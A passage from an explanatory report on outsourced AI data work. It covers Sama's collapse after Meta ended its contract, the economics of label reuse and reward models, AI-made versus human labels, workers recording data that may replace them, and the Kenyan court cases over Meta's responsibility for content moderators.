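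1,108 × (25 / 12) × $115 ≈ $265,000

This is a rough estimate, but it shows that the law adds little to a client's cost of leaving. Sama owes the money as the employer, so the client does not pay it directly.

Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama's letter to creditors blamed lawsuits, which may well have been expensive, but the company had also lost its most important client in Nairobi seven months earlier. A company with several clients of that size would have had a better chance of surviving either the lawsuits or the loss of one client.

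### Why Meta left

Meta said it cancelled the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any such failure.

Grace gave Arends another reason why Meta left. She said managers blamed the Swedish investigation into Meta's smart glasses, for which Sama workers had described the intimate footage they labelled, and that someone then went looking for the people who had talked.

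HapaKenya (2026) reports speculation that Meta was retreating from legal trouble in Kenya, where petitioners are seeking more than $1.6 billion from it and the data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses. But ending the contract does not end the court cases, most of which were already years old when Meta left. And if Grace is right that Meta emptied the work queues in February, on the night the Swedish story appeared, the investigation cannot have been the original trigger.

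The Swedish story is therefore the most likely trigger, though it is harder to say what about it mattered to Meta. The company may have wanted to punish a leak, or it may have decided that a contractor whose staff talked to journalists was unsafe for private recordings, which would fit its remark about standards. Sama's country head said only that client programmes "evolve", as is usual in the industry. Meta could end the contract without settling the question, which is striking from the workers' point of view.

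### How long it takes to leave

| | What the client has to replace | Rough time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Phone assembly plant** | Production lines, nearby parts suppliers, tens of thousands of trained workers | Years |
| **Call centre** | Trained agents, links to customer records | Months |
| **Garment factory** | Sewing capacity, which other factories usually have | The end of an order, often three to six months |
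| **Data-labelling office** | People who know the guidelines | Weeks to two months |
| **Crowdwork platform** | Very little | Days |

These times are typical, but there are exceptions. Apple's suppliers began assembling iPhones in India in 2017, and about eight years later India made roughly a fifth of all iPhones. But clothing brands can leave almost as quickly as Meta did. In the spring of 2020, as the pandemic closed shops, brands cancelled or suspended about $3 billion of orders from Bangladesh within weeks, including clothes that workers had already sewn.

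A garment factory that loses a contract keeps its sewing machines and can use them for another brand. Sama's labellers did Meta's work in Meta's software, so when the contract ended, Sama was left with computers, a building and staff who knew Meta's rules.

### What suppliers and states can bargain for

A client will put up with a more expensive supplier as long as changing would cost even more. If m is the extra price per hour that a vendor charges compared with an equally good rival, H is the number of hours the client expects to buy, and S is the cost of switching, the client stays when

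m × H < S

Suppose a client buys the work of 1,000 people for a year at $10 an hour, which is about 2.1 million hours. If switching means paying a new team for two weeks of training, S is about $800,000, and the vendor can charge at most 38 cents an hour more than its rival. If switching means paying two teams at once for six months, S is about $10.4 million, and the vendor can charge up to $5 an hour more. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a supplier that is easy to replace has trouble passing on a pay rise.

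The same limit applies to governments. A higher minimum wage or a new safety rule raises every local vendor's prices, and clients weigh the increase against the cost of moving the work to another country. Bangladesh raised its minimum wage for garment workers by 56% at the end of 2023 without losing its industry, partly because no other country could quickly replace four million workers. Kenya has far fewer data workers, and the few companies that buy their work already have vendors elsewhere.

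Stricter employment law can leave the client unaffected. In July 2026 a Kenyan court made redundancies harder to justify (Ndege 2026, *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*). This makes it harder for a vendor to shed staff after losing a contract, but it does not stop the client from leaving. It might also make vendors more reluctant to offer long contracts.

The threat that a client will leave can affect workers and governments even when the client stays. Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung after he led an attempt to unionise its Facebook moderators in 2019, and wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that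 it has in effect taken Meta's side.

Contracts can leave faster in data work than in clothing, but this is mainly a difference of degree, since clothing brands have long made factories and countries compete for their orders. The difference becomes more serious when switching suppliers costs less than almost any improvement that workers or governments ask for. Data work on platforms has probably reached that point. Offices are in a slightly stronger position because a new team needs training.

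The speed at which contracts leave also does not fully explain the lack of upgrading. Meta stayed with Sama for nine years, longer than many clothing companies stay with a factory, yet Sama still had little to sell to anyone else. The East Asian and Indian companies used their years with foreign clients to learn design, project management and marketing. Meta kept the equivalent stages in-house, so longer notice would have softened the layoffs but probably would not have made Sama a more advanced company.

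Some suppliers can bargain for more. A country whose language a developer needs is harder to leave, because speakers are scarce elsewhere. A vendor with its own software and many clients can survive losing one of them. Governments could agree on common minimum terms so that clients gain less by moving from Nairobi to Kampala, though each government would be tempted to undercut the others. Clothing unions have sometimes won agreements by organising at suppliers and negotiating with them. Ahmad thinks this is much harder in AI, where confidentiality agreements often keep workers from knowing which company their work is for.

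## Labelled data as a lasting product that can replace its makers

A client that leaves a garment factory gets no more shirts from it, but one that leaves a data vendor can keep training models for years on the labels it has bought. Some of those models may then label new data and could replace the workers who made the original labels. This is the strongest argument that AI data work differs from earlier outsourcing.

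### Paying once for many uses

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human preference label, a record of which of two answers a person preferred, costs about $1.30. They based this on an older project whose crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 and produced roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. If the labour costs L and developers train on the data n times, the labour cost per use is L / n.

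| Times used (n) | Labour cost per use | Per example, with 45,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $1.33 |
| 10 | $6,000 | 13 cents |
| 1,000 | $60 | 0.13 cents |

Reuse on this scale is realistic. For experiments in 2026, Banerjee and colleagues used comparisons that labellers had made for OpenAI in 2020 and for Anthropic in 2022. Anyone can download both datasets. Labellers normally get a single payment, however often their work is used. But data go out of date, as Meta found with Llama 2, so developers keep buying more.

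A strike by data workers is weaker when the client can keep using the labels they have already made. Suppose that a clothing brand and an AI developer each earn $1 million a month from the work of one group of people, and that both groups stop work for three months. If the brand has no stock and no other supplier, it loses $3 million. The developer still has its old labels, so if the lack of new ones lowers its income by 2% in the first month, 4% in the second and 6% in the third, it loses $120,000. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer competing closely with its rivals might lose much more. A strike would also hurt the client immediately if the workers check outputs as they appear, as the annotators in Madagascar who watched shop cameras did. But people who produce training data have most of their bargaining power before they deliver it.

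Musicians have also faced this problem. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records instead of hiring live bands. The record companies had stockpiled recordings. Decca held out for about a year, and the two largest companies for more than two, before agreeing to pay a sum for every record sold into a fund for live performances. Labour that leaves behind a reusable product therefore has a precedent, though not in the outsourced industries that the similarity argument draws on. Unlike any union of data workers, the musicians' union also represented most of the workers the companies wanted to hire.

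### How people's choices train a scoring model

Labels can also do more than sit in a file. A reward model turns them into software that makes the same kind of judgement, as the procedure behind InstructGPT shows:

1. A labeller reads answers A and B to the same prompt and prefers A.
2. The untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this predicts only a 43% chance that a person would prefer A.
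3. The training program measures the error as −ln(0.43), or about 0.85. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that A's score rises and B's falls. At 0.6 and 0.1, the predicted chance is 62% and the error is 0.47.
4. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has compared.
5. The reward model then scores the chatbot's new answers in the labellers' place.

In the last step, OpenAI's reward model scored about 256,000 answers without any labeller having to read them. People had supplied the judgement once, and the model then applied it as often as OpenAI wanted.

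The next step was to automate the comparisons. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes AI-generated feedback as a cheaper alternative to human comparisons. In Banerjee and colleagues' method, one model plays a user with a given personality, such as a teacher or a nurse, and writes the user's side of a conversation. It then writes two replies. A second, larger model compares the replies 32 times, with their order shuffled so that neither benefits from coming first, and the majority vote becomes the label. Each example costs one to two cents, and a human label costs about 65 to 130 times as much.

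The cheap labels still depend on human labour. The model that wrote the conversations had learned partly from answers that people wrote, and the figure of one or two cents does not include those people's pay.

### How good the models' labels are

The best-known early test is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), which compared ChatGPT with well-rated American workers on Mechanical Turk at classifying 6,183 tweets and news articles by topic, stance and other features. ChatGPT agreed with trained research assistants about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It was also more consistent, with two runs giving the same label at least 91% of the time, compared with 56% for two crowdworkers, although running one model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people.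 The ChatGPT of early 2023 was still often wrong. On one set of tweets, it judged relevance correctly only 59% of the time.

More recent models come close to careful human readers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts by the same rules. The table shows their agreement, corrected for chance.

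| | Between the three researchers | Between models and researchers (all but the oldest model) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven clearer tasks** | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| **Seven less clear tasks** | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the researchers. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. This suggests that vague instructions cause many of the supposed labelling errors over which a vendor's staff can lose pay or a contract. The 165 crowdworkers who labelled some of the texts agreed with the researchers much less than the models did. The researchers had not trained as a team, and a well-trained team might have beaten the models, but the result still looks bad for people who sell simple text labels on a platform.

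A label can be accurate without being useful for training, and Banerjee and colleagues tested usefulness directly. They trained three small open models on preference data made by humans or by models, spending the same amount on each kind. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, model-made data did as well as human data or better. On general helpfulness, human data became competitive at about $13,000 and overtook the best model-made data for two of the three models. On summarising, human data never caught up. Mixing the two kinds usually gave worse results than using the better of the two alone.

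This favours model-made labels, but most of their benefit came in the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which more of them added little and sometimes did harm. Human data kept improving the models as the budget grew. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the early ceiling to the quality of the model-made data, which all came from one small model. A stronger model might raise that ceiling. They used a model to judge the results, though it agreed with two human judges about as often as those two agreed with each other.

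*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that people need to validate model-made labels, and *DALL* (2026) calls fully automatic labelling often unreliable. Both rely heavily on tests of older models such as GPT-3.5, so their warnings may not apply to current models. But *DALL* also says that people increasingly correct a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, which fits the other evidence.

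For some work, nobody needs to label the answers. A computer can check whether a program runs and gives the right result, so a model can learn to program by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals to write rubrics, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the American journalist Josh Dzieza. A model can then use the rubric to grade answers. If an expert spends five hours on a rubric at $85 an hour, it costs $425, or about four cents an answer when used on 10,000 answers.

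Automatic checks can be wrong too. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and that a check of 138 of the problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Somebody has to find such faults, though models could come to do this too.

### Will data work eliminate itself?

In a passage that Longreads reprinted, Dzieza argues that the number of data workers may keep rising but that each gig will last only until machines can mimic it. People take years to become experts, and Dzieza expects them to run out of skills to sell.

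Gray and Suri made the opposing forecast in *Ghost Work*. They call the gap between what computers and people can do automation's "last mile", and argue that it moves but never closes. Once software can recognise a cat, companies want it to recognise a tumour, which creates new work for people. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, similarly expects demand for specialised knowledge to grow as models improve, and says more than 800 occupations in the United States include work on which nobody has tested models. Mercor profits if investors believe this. Casilli, who has no such interest, told AFP in *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) that generative AI will need human-verified data for as long as it relies on automated learning.

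The two forecasts are easier to reconcile than they look. The number of people in work at any time is roughly

projects started per month × months per project × people per project

If vendors start 20 projects a month, each lasting six months and employing 100 people, 12,000 people have work at any time. If models learn faster and projects last only three months, vendors have to start 40 a month to keep 12,000 people employed. Total employment is the same, but each person's project ends after three months instead of six.

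Mercor's growth is consistent with this. It paid its contractors about $1.5 million a day in October 2025, and about $2 million by the following January (Fortune, 2026). In June its annualised revenue was more than $2 billion, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Mercor pays contractors two-thirds of its revenue, which at that rate would be about $3.7 million a day. Growth in pay overstates growth in jobs, however, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than an hour of captcha-solving.

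The jobs can be very short. Katya, a content marketer in Dzieza's feature, lost work to ChatGPT and then joined a Mercor project writing ideal answers and rubrics. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor said it was over. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes to sign a contract and join a training call. Nothing suggests an AI model had learned her task in two days, so projects also end for reasons other than automation.

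The strongest evidence that data workers help eliminate their own jobs comes from simple work. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators, roughly a third of the team, and said it would hire ten times as many specialists. At about the same time, Wired reported that GlobalLogic appeared to be using its raters' work to build a system that would rate Google's answers automatically, and that more than 200 raters had lost their jobs. Those job losses came during a dispute about working conditions, so automation may not have been the reason. The image-labelling jobs that once employed many Venezuelans have also become scarce.

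The tasks that replaced earlier labelling work need different workers. 硅星人 describes a shift from tagging data to designing tasks and building simulated workplaces and automatic checkers. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business programs for AI agents to practise on. A simulated accounting program may need a few engineers and accountants, whereas a dataset of street scenes once needed thousands of labellers. According to 茄子's account of Mercor's finances, some researchers expect these simulated environments to replace human feedback in some cases.

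So far, Gray and Suri have been right about the industry, and Dzieza about the individual tasks. A labeller in Caracas may still lose out, because new work at the last mile goes to whoever has the skills for it. The last mile may also stop moving. Gray and Suri wrote when a model could replace a person at one narrow task, and models can now do much of the work of finding their own weaknesses, writing rubrics and checking results. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. According to 硅星人, AI developers have also begun to work out what they gain from each purchase and to drop vendors whose data disappoint. A few years of fast growth can't show what will happen once models match experts at most of what experts know.

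### Training one's own replacement

In the Communications Workers of America's survey of data workers, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed they were training it to replace themselves.

Expert data work is often plainly linked to the worker's own occupation. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, works for Mercor critiquing news articles written by AI. He told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that stopping would not prevent anything. He is very probably right, because Mercor's network has more than five million people, and one person who refuses loses the pay and changes nothing. If a whole profession refused, that might slow the work down, but its members are scattered, do not know one another and often need the money.

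Employers have long used workers' knowledge to do without them:

- **Time-and-motion study.** From about 1912, the American consultants Frank and Lillian Gilbreth filmed workers to find the quickest way to do a job. Managers could then teach that way to cheaper and less experienced staff.
- **Recorded machining.** In the late 1940s General Electric built machine tools that recorded a machinist's movements on magnetic tape and repeated them without the machinist.
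- **Training a successor.** In 2014 Disney told about 250 technology staff in Florida that they would lose their jobs, and some of them had to train replacements brought in by an Indian outsourcing company.
- **Call scripts.** Companies wrote down what agents should say to predictable questions, and later put the same questions and answers into telephone menus and chatbots.

These cases show that capturing a worker's skill is an old practice, and the General Electric machine closely resembles data work. But its tape could only reproduce the part the machinist had made, and a telephone menu can only handle the questions on its list. A trained model can handle cases nobody recorded, and its developer can sell it to thousands of employers at once. Disney's replacements were also people, who needed wages and could have joined a union, whereas a model costs little to copy and can't go on strike.

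The difference is partly one of degree, since each older method also made some workers easier to replace. It matters most when choosing remedies. Unions and governments may be able to raise the pay for a job that moves to their country. But if a model does the job, there is no next worker to benefit from better terms, so the workers' best chance is to bargain over the data before they hand it over.

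### Faces, homes and hands as raw material

Some data workers supply a record of themselves. The French workers who recorded their voices and the Venezuelans who sold sets of selfies were doing this years ago. In 2026 the demand spread to video of people's hands. Robots still struggle with tasks such as sewing, so developers want millions of hours of video from head-mounted cameras, which they call egocentric data. *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers have worn such cameras.

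The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports interviews with 20 garment workers from two factories near Delhi, one of which belongs to Pearl Global, a supplier to Zara, Gap and Primark. Managers told some workers that the cameras recording them would impress clients, and told others that the videos were for training. The workers got a carton of mango drink in return for being recorded. A young tailor and his friends took out the memory cards and found recordings of their hands and everything they had said.

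Egolab, the start-up behind the cameras, offered factories free reports on how workers spent their time. A sample report attributed 51% of idle time to socialising. The Gilbreths also used film to study workers, but they could not have sold the same footage to a robot maker.

The workers kept taking the cameras off, which spoiled both the recordings and the productivity reports. A manager said nobody wore one for a full shift, and the trial ended at both factories after two weeks. The workers do not seem to have organised this formally, and the trial may have ended for other reasons, since a wave of strikes over pay was under way at the time. Still, it is a good example of the power workers have before delivery, because taking off a camera does not affect footage that a robot company already has.

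Payment for such footage varies widely. One estimate quoted by The India Forum puts robotics companies' spending at $1.5 billion over three years for 100 million to a billion hours, or $1.50 to $15 an hour. An Indian housewife who films herself slicing mangoes earns just over $2 an hour, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). A Guardian investigation summarised by GoodElectronics found that factories received payment for their workers' recordings, and that many workers did not fully know how the recordings would be used.

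Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in the southern Indian town of Karur for $90 a month, about 40 cents an hour. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that she had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what it was for. Her own job may be fairly safe, because one household robot on the market costs $20,000, more than 18 years of her pay, and electricity in much of India is expensive and unreliable. But a robot maker can use her movements to train machines for countries where a packer earns 30 or 40 times as much. Data made where labour is cheap may therefore first replace workers in richer countries, and unlike in ordinary offshoring, their jobs would not move to another country.

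Where the data is collected also matters. Objectways, the company that collects data in Karur, has built a mock three-bedroom house where its staff film themselves doing chores. It also pays Americans to film their own housework, because Indian families often eat from steel plates, and a robot that learned to grip steel might break china plates in an American home.

Office workers and app users leave similar records. People in the industry told 硅星人 that Chinese AI developers will pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in a program, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work. The seller is usually the company that runs the program, and its users may never learn that they took part.

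Call centres have also recorded their workers for decades, but mainly to supervise them, and the tapes had little value to anyone else. Footage of a data worker's face, voice or home can be sold as a product, and the worker can't take it back once a model has been trained on it. When an assembler at Foxconn resigns, the phones she worked on contain no such record of her.

### Whose judgement the product contains

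A chatbot's manner comes partly from the people who rated its answers. OpenAI used about 40 labellers' judgments of what makes an answer helpful to train InstructGPT, which served as a model for ChatGPT. When OpenAI surveyed the labellers, 19 replied, and the largest groups among them were Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer a formal reply to a casual one, the reward model learns to score the formal reply higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points. Training the chatbot to maximise this score may then push it towards formal replies nearly every time, so that the preference of the other 40% almost disappears from the product. Developers reduce this effect, but do not eliminate it, by penalising large changes to the chatbot.

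Kenyan data workers have turned this into a claim on the product with the slogan "AI is African Intelligence", which Koebler used as a headline. Sama once had a sign outside its Nairobi office calling the company the soul of AI. The slogan is partly right, because models carry the judgement of the people who trained them. But those people came from many countries and applied rules that the client wrote. According to a popular theory, chatbots use the word "delve" so often because of raters in Nigeria or Kenya, where it is said to be more common in formal English. The theory is hard to test because developers rarely disclose who rated what.

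A tailor's skill also ends up in the suit, but the tailor has to work again to make the next one. A rater's judgement keeps shaping a chatbot's answers after the rater has left, so a one-off payment looks less fair for the rater than for the tailor. Paying each rater a royalty would be difficult because nobody can trace a chatbot's sentence back to the person who once preferred one like it. The musicians' agreement of the 1940s avoided this difficulty by requiring payments into a common fund.

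## Who answers for the conditions of the work

The musicians' fund worked because record companies accepted that they owed something to performers they did not employ. Clothing brands resisted the same idea for years, until campaigners, unions and legislators made some of them accept part of it. If AI data work resembles clothing production, remedies used in the clothing industry should suit it too, and several do, at least in principle. The main difficulty is binding the client to these remedies, because a vendor that improves conditions by itself can still lose the contract.

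### How clothing brands came to accept some responsibility

In the early 1990s Nike owned almost none of the factories that made its shoes, and its managers treated conditions there as the contractors' responsibility. Activists publicised low pay in Indonesia, and in 1996 *Life* magazine printed a photograph of a Pakistani boy stitching a Nike football. Nike had written a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992 and later sent auditors to check whether they followed it. Most large brands also adopted codes and audits.

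Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, obtained Nike's audit results for more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. He found that conditions at almost 80% of them had stayed the same or worsened. Although two Mexican factories had similar audit scores, Locke and his colleagues found that workers at one of them earned more, had more say over how they worked and did less compulsory overtime.

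Locke concluded that audits alone do little, partly because brands cause some of the problems auditors look for. If a brand changes an order late and keeps the delivery date, the factory makes up the time with overtime. The Indian annotation centres had a similar problem when clients asked for higher hourly targets than the centres thought realistic. An auditor who visited only the centre would see rushed staff and might blame its managers.

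Audits also missed deadly hazards. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, a few weeks after auditors had certified the factory to a well-known labour standard. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed seven months later. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract rather than a voluntary code of conduct. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers.

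Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands paid for the inspections, and each had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the scheme. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and have a court in its home country enforce the result. They brought two such cases, and in one the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

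By 2021 factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. But the Accord dealt only with safety. Mark Anner, a labour scholar, calculated that the prices brands paid for Bangladeshi clothes fell by about 13% in the years after Rana Plaza. The brands that paid for safer buildings were therefore also making it harder for factories to raise wages.

No such agreement exists for AI data work, but it is fairly easy to see what one would contain.

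| Term of the Bangladesh Accord | Equivalent for data work |
|---|---|
| Brands tell the inspectors which factories they use | Clients disclose their vendors |
| Engineers inspect buildings and publish reports | Inspectors examine pay records, targets and psychological care |
| Brands make sure factories can afford repairs | Clients pay enough to cover a living wage, waiting time and counselling |
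| Brands keep up their orders for the first two years | Clients keep up their orders or give long notice |
| Workers may refuse to enter an unsafe building | Workers may refuse disturbing material without losing pay |
| Unions can take brands to binding arbitration | Unions can take clients to binding arbitration |

More than 200 clothing brands signed the Accord on factory safety after the Rana Plaza collapse. A similar agreement for data work could cover a large part of the industry with a handful of AI developers, since five technology companies buy from at least 30 vendors. The Accord's commitment to keep up orders would have mattered a great deal in Nairobi, where 1,108 people at Sama lost their jobs when a single client left. But data work has had no disaster comparable to Rana Plaza to make clients fear for their reputations. Standards would also be harder to set, because an engineer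 can say with some confidence whether a pillar will hold, while the parties would have to negotiate what counts as a fair target or a safe amount of violent material.

### Ratings and buying guidelines

Fairwork, the research project that compared crowdworkers in richer and poorer countries, scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company can improve its score by showing that it has made changes before Fairwork publishes the result. Sama's 2023 changes, including higher basic pay and 12-month contracts, came out of this process, but the company still received only five points.

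Fairwork therefore achieved more at Sama than most of Nike's audits did at its suppliers. But it rated a vendor, and the jobs still ended when Meta left in 2026. Vendors also have limited commercial reason to seek a good rating. Vota recalls Sama's clients telling researchers that its social impact was "the cherry on top", and Sama saying in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Clients who see ethical treatment as an extra probably won't pay much more for it.

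Some AI developers have written rules for their own purchasing. In 2022, Google DeepMind published guidelines that it had developed with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. Its researchers are supposed to pay at least a local living wage, test a task on a small scale first, choose suitable workers, give clear instructions and give workers a way to ask questions. The small-scale test could prevent some unfair rejections, because a researcher who sees how long a task takes and where the instructions fail can correct both. These rules address the client's behaviour, which Locke found audits neglect. However, no outside body enforces them, and a worker who earns less than the promised wage can't use them to claim the difference.

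Google's treatment of its American contractors shows how easily a company can withdraw voluntary standards. In 2019 it began requiring its US suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, although many raters worked too few hours to qualify. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google was dropping these requirements. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American union law, had recently ruled that Google was a joint employer of contract staff at YouTube Music and had to bargain with their union. A client that sets its vendors' wages looks more like an employer, so employment law can discourage the standards that campaigners ask for. A law that made the client responsible whether or not it set such standards would remove this incentive to avoid them.

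### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, whom Sama dismissed after he tried to organise its Facebook moderators, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in May 2022. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, he alleges that misleading job advertisements did not tell applicants what they would have to watch, which he regards as forced labour. He also alleges that Sama brought in workers from other African countries under false pretences, which he calls human trafficking. A Sama spokesperson described the allegations as "both inaccurate and disappointing".

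In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued after Meta moved its East African moderation from Sama to another company, Majorel. MyJoyOnline reports that they told the court they had lost their jobs for trying to organise a union and that Majorel would not hire them. They allege that Meta told Majorel not to. Their case and Motaung's mainly concern the moderation of Facebook posts, which isn't always AI data work. But labellers also worked for Meta through Sama, some of them in Meta's software, so a judgment on Meta's responsibility for moderators would probably affect labellers too.

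Meta's first defence is that Kenyan courts have no power over it, because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland and does no business in Kenya. The courts have repeatedly rejected this. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias recounts how a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case in February 2023, partly because it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. The Court of Appeal let both cases continue in September 2024. Meta then asked the labour court to wait for an appeal to the Supreme Court, but the judge refused, according to Mwananchi.

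The second defence, that Meta did not employ the moderators, matters more for other supply chains. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya held that Meta was their "true employer". Nothias reports that the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Meta's own software to review content. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) calls the ruling probably the first of its kind in the world. Foxglove is a British legal group that supports the moderators, so it has reason to stress the ruling's importance.

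The ruling was interim, and its practical effect is uncertain. Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Meta agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the talks failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of stalling. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

The labour court has since joined the two cases. On 22 April 2026 it ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director who had made a written statement for the company, to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators say it was misleading to claim that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also summoned people who had made statements for Sama, and refused Sama's request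 to throw out Motaung's amended claim. These procedural decisions clear the way for a trial but do not settle who is right. In November 2026 the cases were still testing whether Meta could avoid responsibility by never formally employing the moderators, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

Sama's liquidation, which Perrigo reported that month, makes this question more urgent. If the moderators win against Sama alone, they will have to compete with its other creditors for its remaining assets.

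### How much a lawsuit can change

In the United States, clients have already paid for harm to contractors' staff. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with about 11,250 current and former American moderators, or roughly $4,600 each before lawyers' fees. Most of them had worked for outside companies. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing.

A client that thinks only about money will spend on prevention when

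p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the client eventually has to pay, L is the payment per worker, and c is the cost of prevention per worker. If weekly counselling costs $25 a session, c is $1,300 a year. If L is $4,600 and p is 20%, the expected payment is $920, so it is cheaper for the client to take the risk. If p rises to 50%, the expected payment is $2,300 and counselling is cheaper. All of these figures except the $4,600 are illustrative. Meta's arguments about jurisdiction matter even to workers who never sue, because a ruling that clients can be liable in Kenya would raise p for every contract there.

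L. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a new case against Meta and Sama. The claim comes to 120 million shillings, or about $930,000, for each moderator, though courts often award much less than claimants ask for. Petitioners in Kenya also want $1.6 billion from Meta, but according to Nothias, that well-known sum is for a fund to compensate victims of hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war. It does not concern working conditions.

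Governments can also lower p. Two months after the Court of Appeal's decision, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, had to defend a bill on outsourcing. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the bill as a way to regulate the industry, while Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* emphasises the protection it would give clients. The two descriptions are compatible, because making the vendor liable for every claim can leave the client liable for none. According to Kenyans.co.ke, Cheruiyot argued that the changes would make Kenya more attractive to investors.

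Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in September 2025, after the Senate passed it. Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, reports their claim that large technology companies and their local contractors had lobbied for it. The bill is separate from an act of the same name that took effect in December 2024 and amended banking and other business laws. If a version that protects clients became law, Kenyan workers would depend on vendors that can lose most of their income in a month. Cheruiyot's argument has some force, however, because clients can easily send the work to a country where nobody can sue them.

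### Psychological injury

Moderators who sued in Kenya describe lasting harm from videos of killings, abuse and mutilation. Some told the Associated Press that they watched such material eight hours a day for 60,000 shillings ($414) a month. They also accused Sama of doing little to provide proper counselling, according to the agency's report on ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Facebook and Sama have defended their practices. One former moderator, who had taught university science in his own country, began to see his friends' faces in the shadows within weeks of starting, according to Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*.

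The most systematic evidence comes from Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He assessed 144 of the 185 people then in the moderators' case and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, which he rated severe or extreme in 81% of them. Those who volunteered may have been the worst affected, but even if none of the other 41 had the disorder, about 117 of the 185 (63%) would have it in severe or extreme form.

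This is strong evidence that the people who sued were ill, but weaker evidence about the cause, because there was no comparison group and some moderators came from countries at war. People who sue over an injury are also more likely to have one, so the figures can't be applied to moderators in general, let alone to people who outline pedestrians or write legal questions. They are most relevant to labellers who handle similar material, such as the Kenyans who worked on OpenAI's filter.

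Textile workers have suffered a comparable slow injury. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, often after years of exposure. American mill owners long disputed that the work caused it. In 1978 the US government limited dust in the air, and the disease became much rarer. A rule for data work could similarly limit hours spent on violent material, without requiring each worker to prove what caused an illness. It would have to cover former workers too, because symptoms can last longer than a three-month contract.

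### Unions and associations

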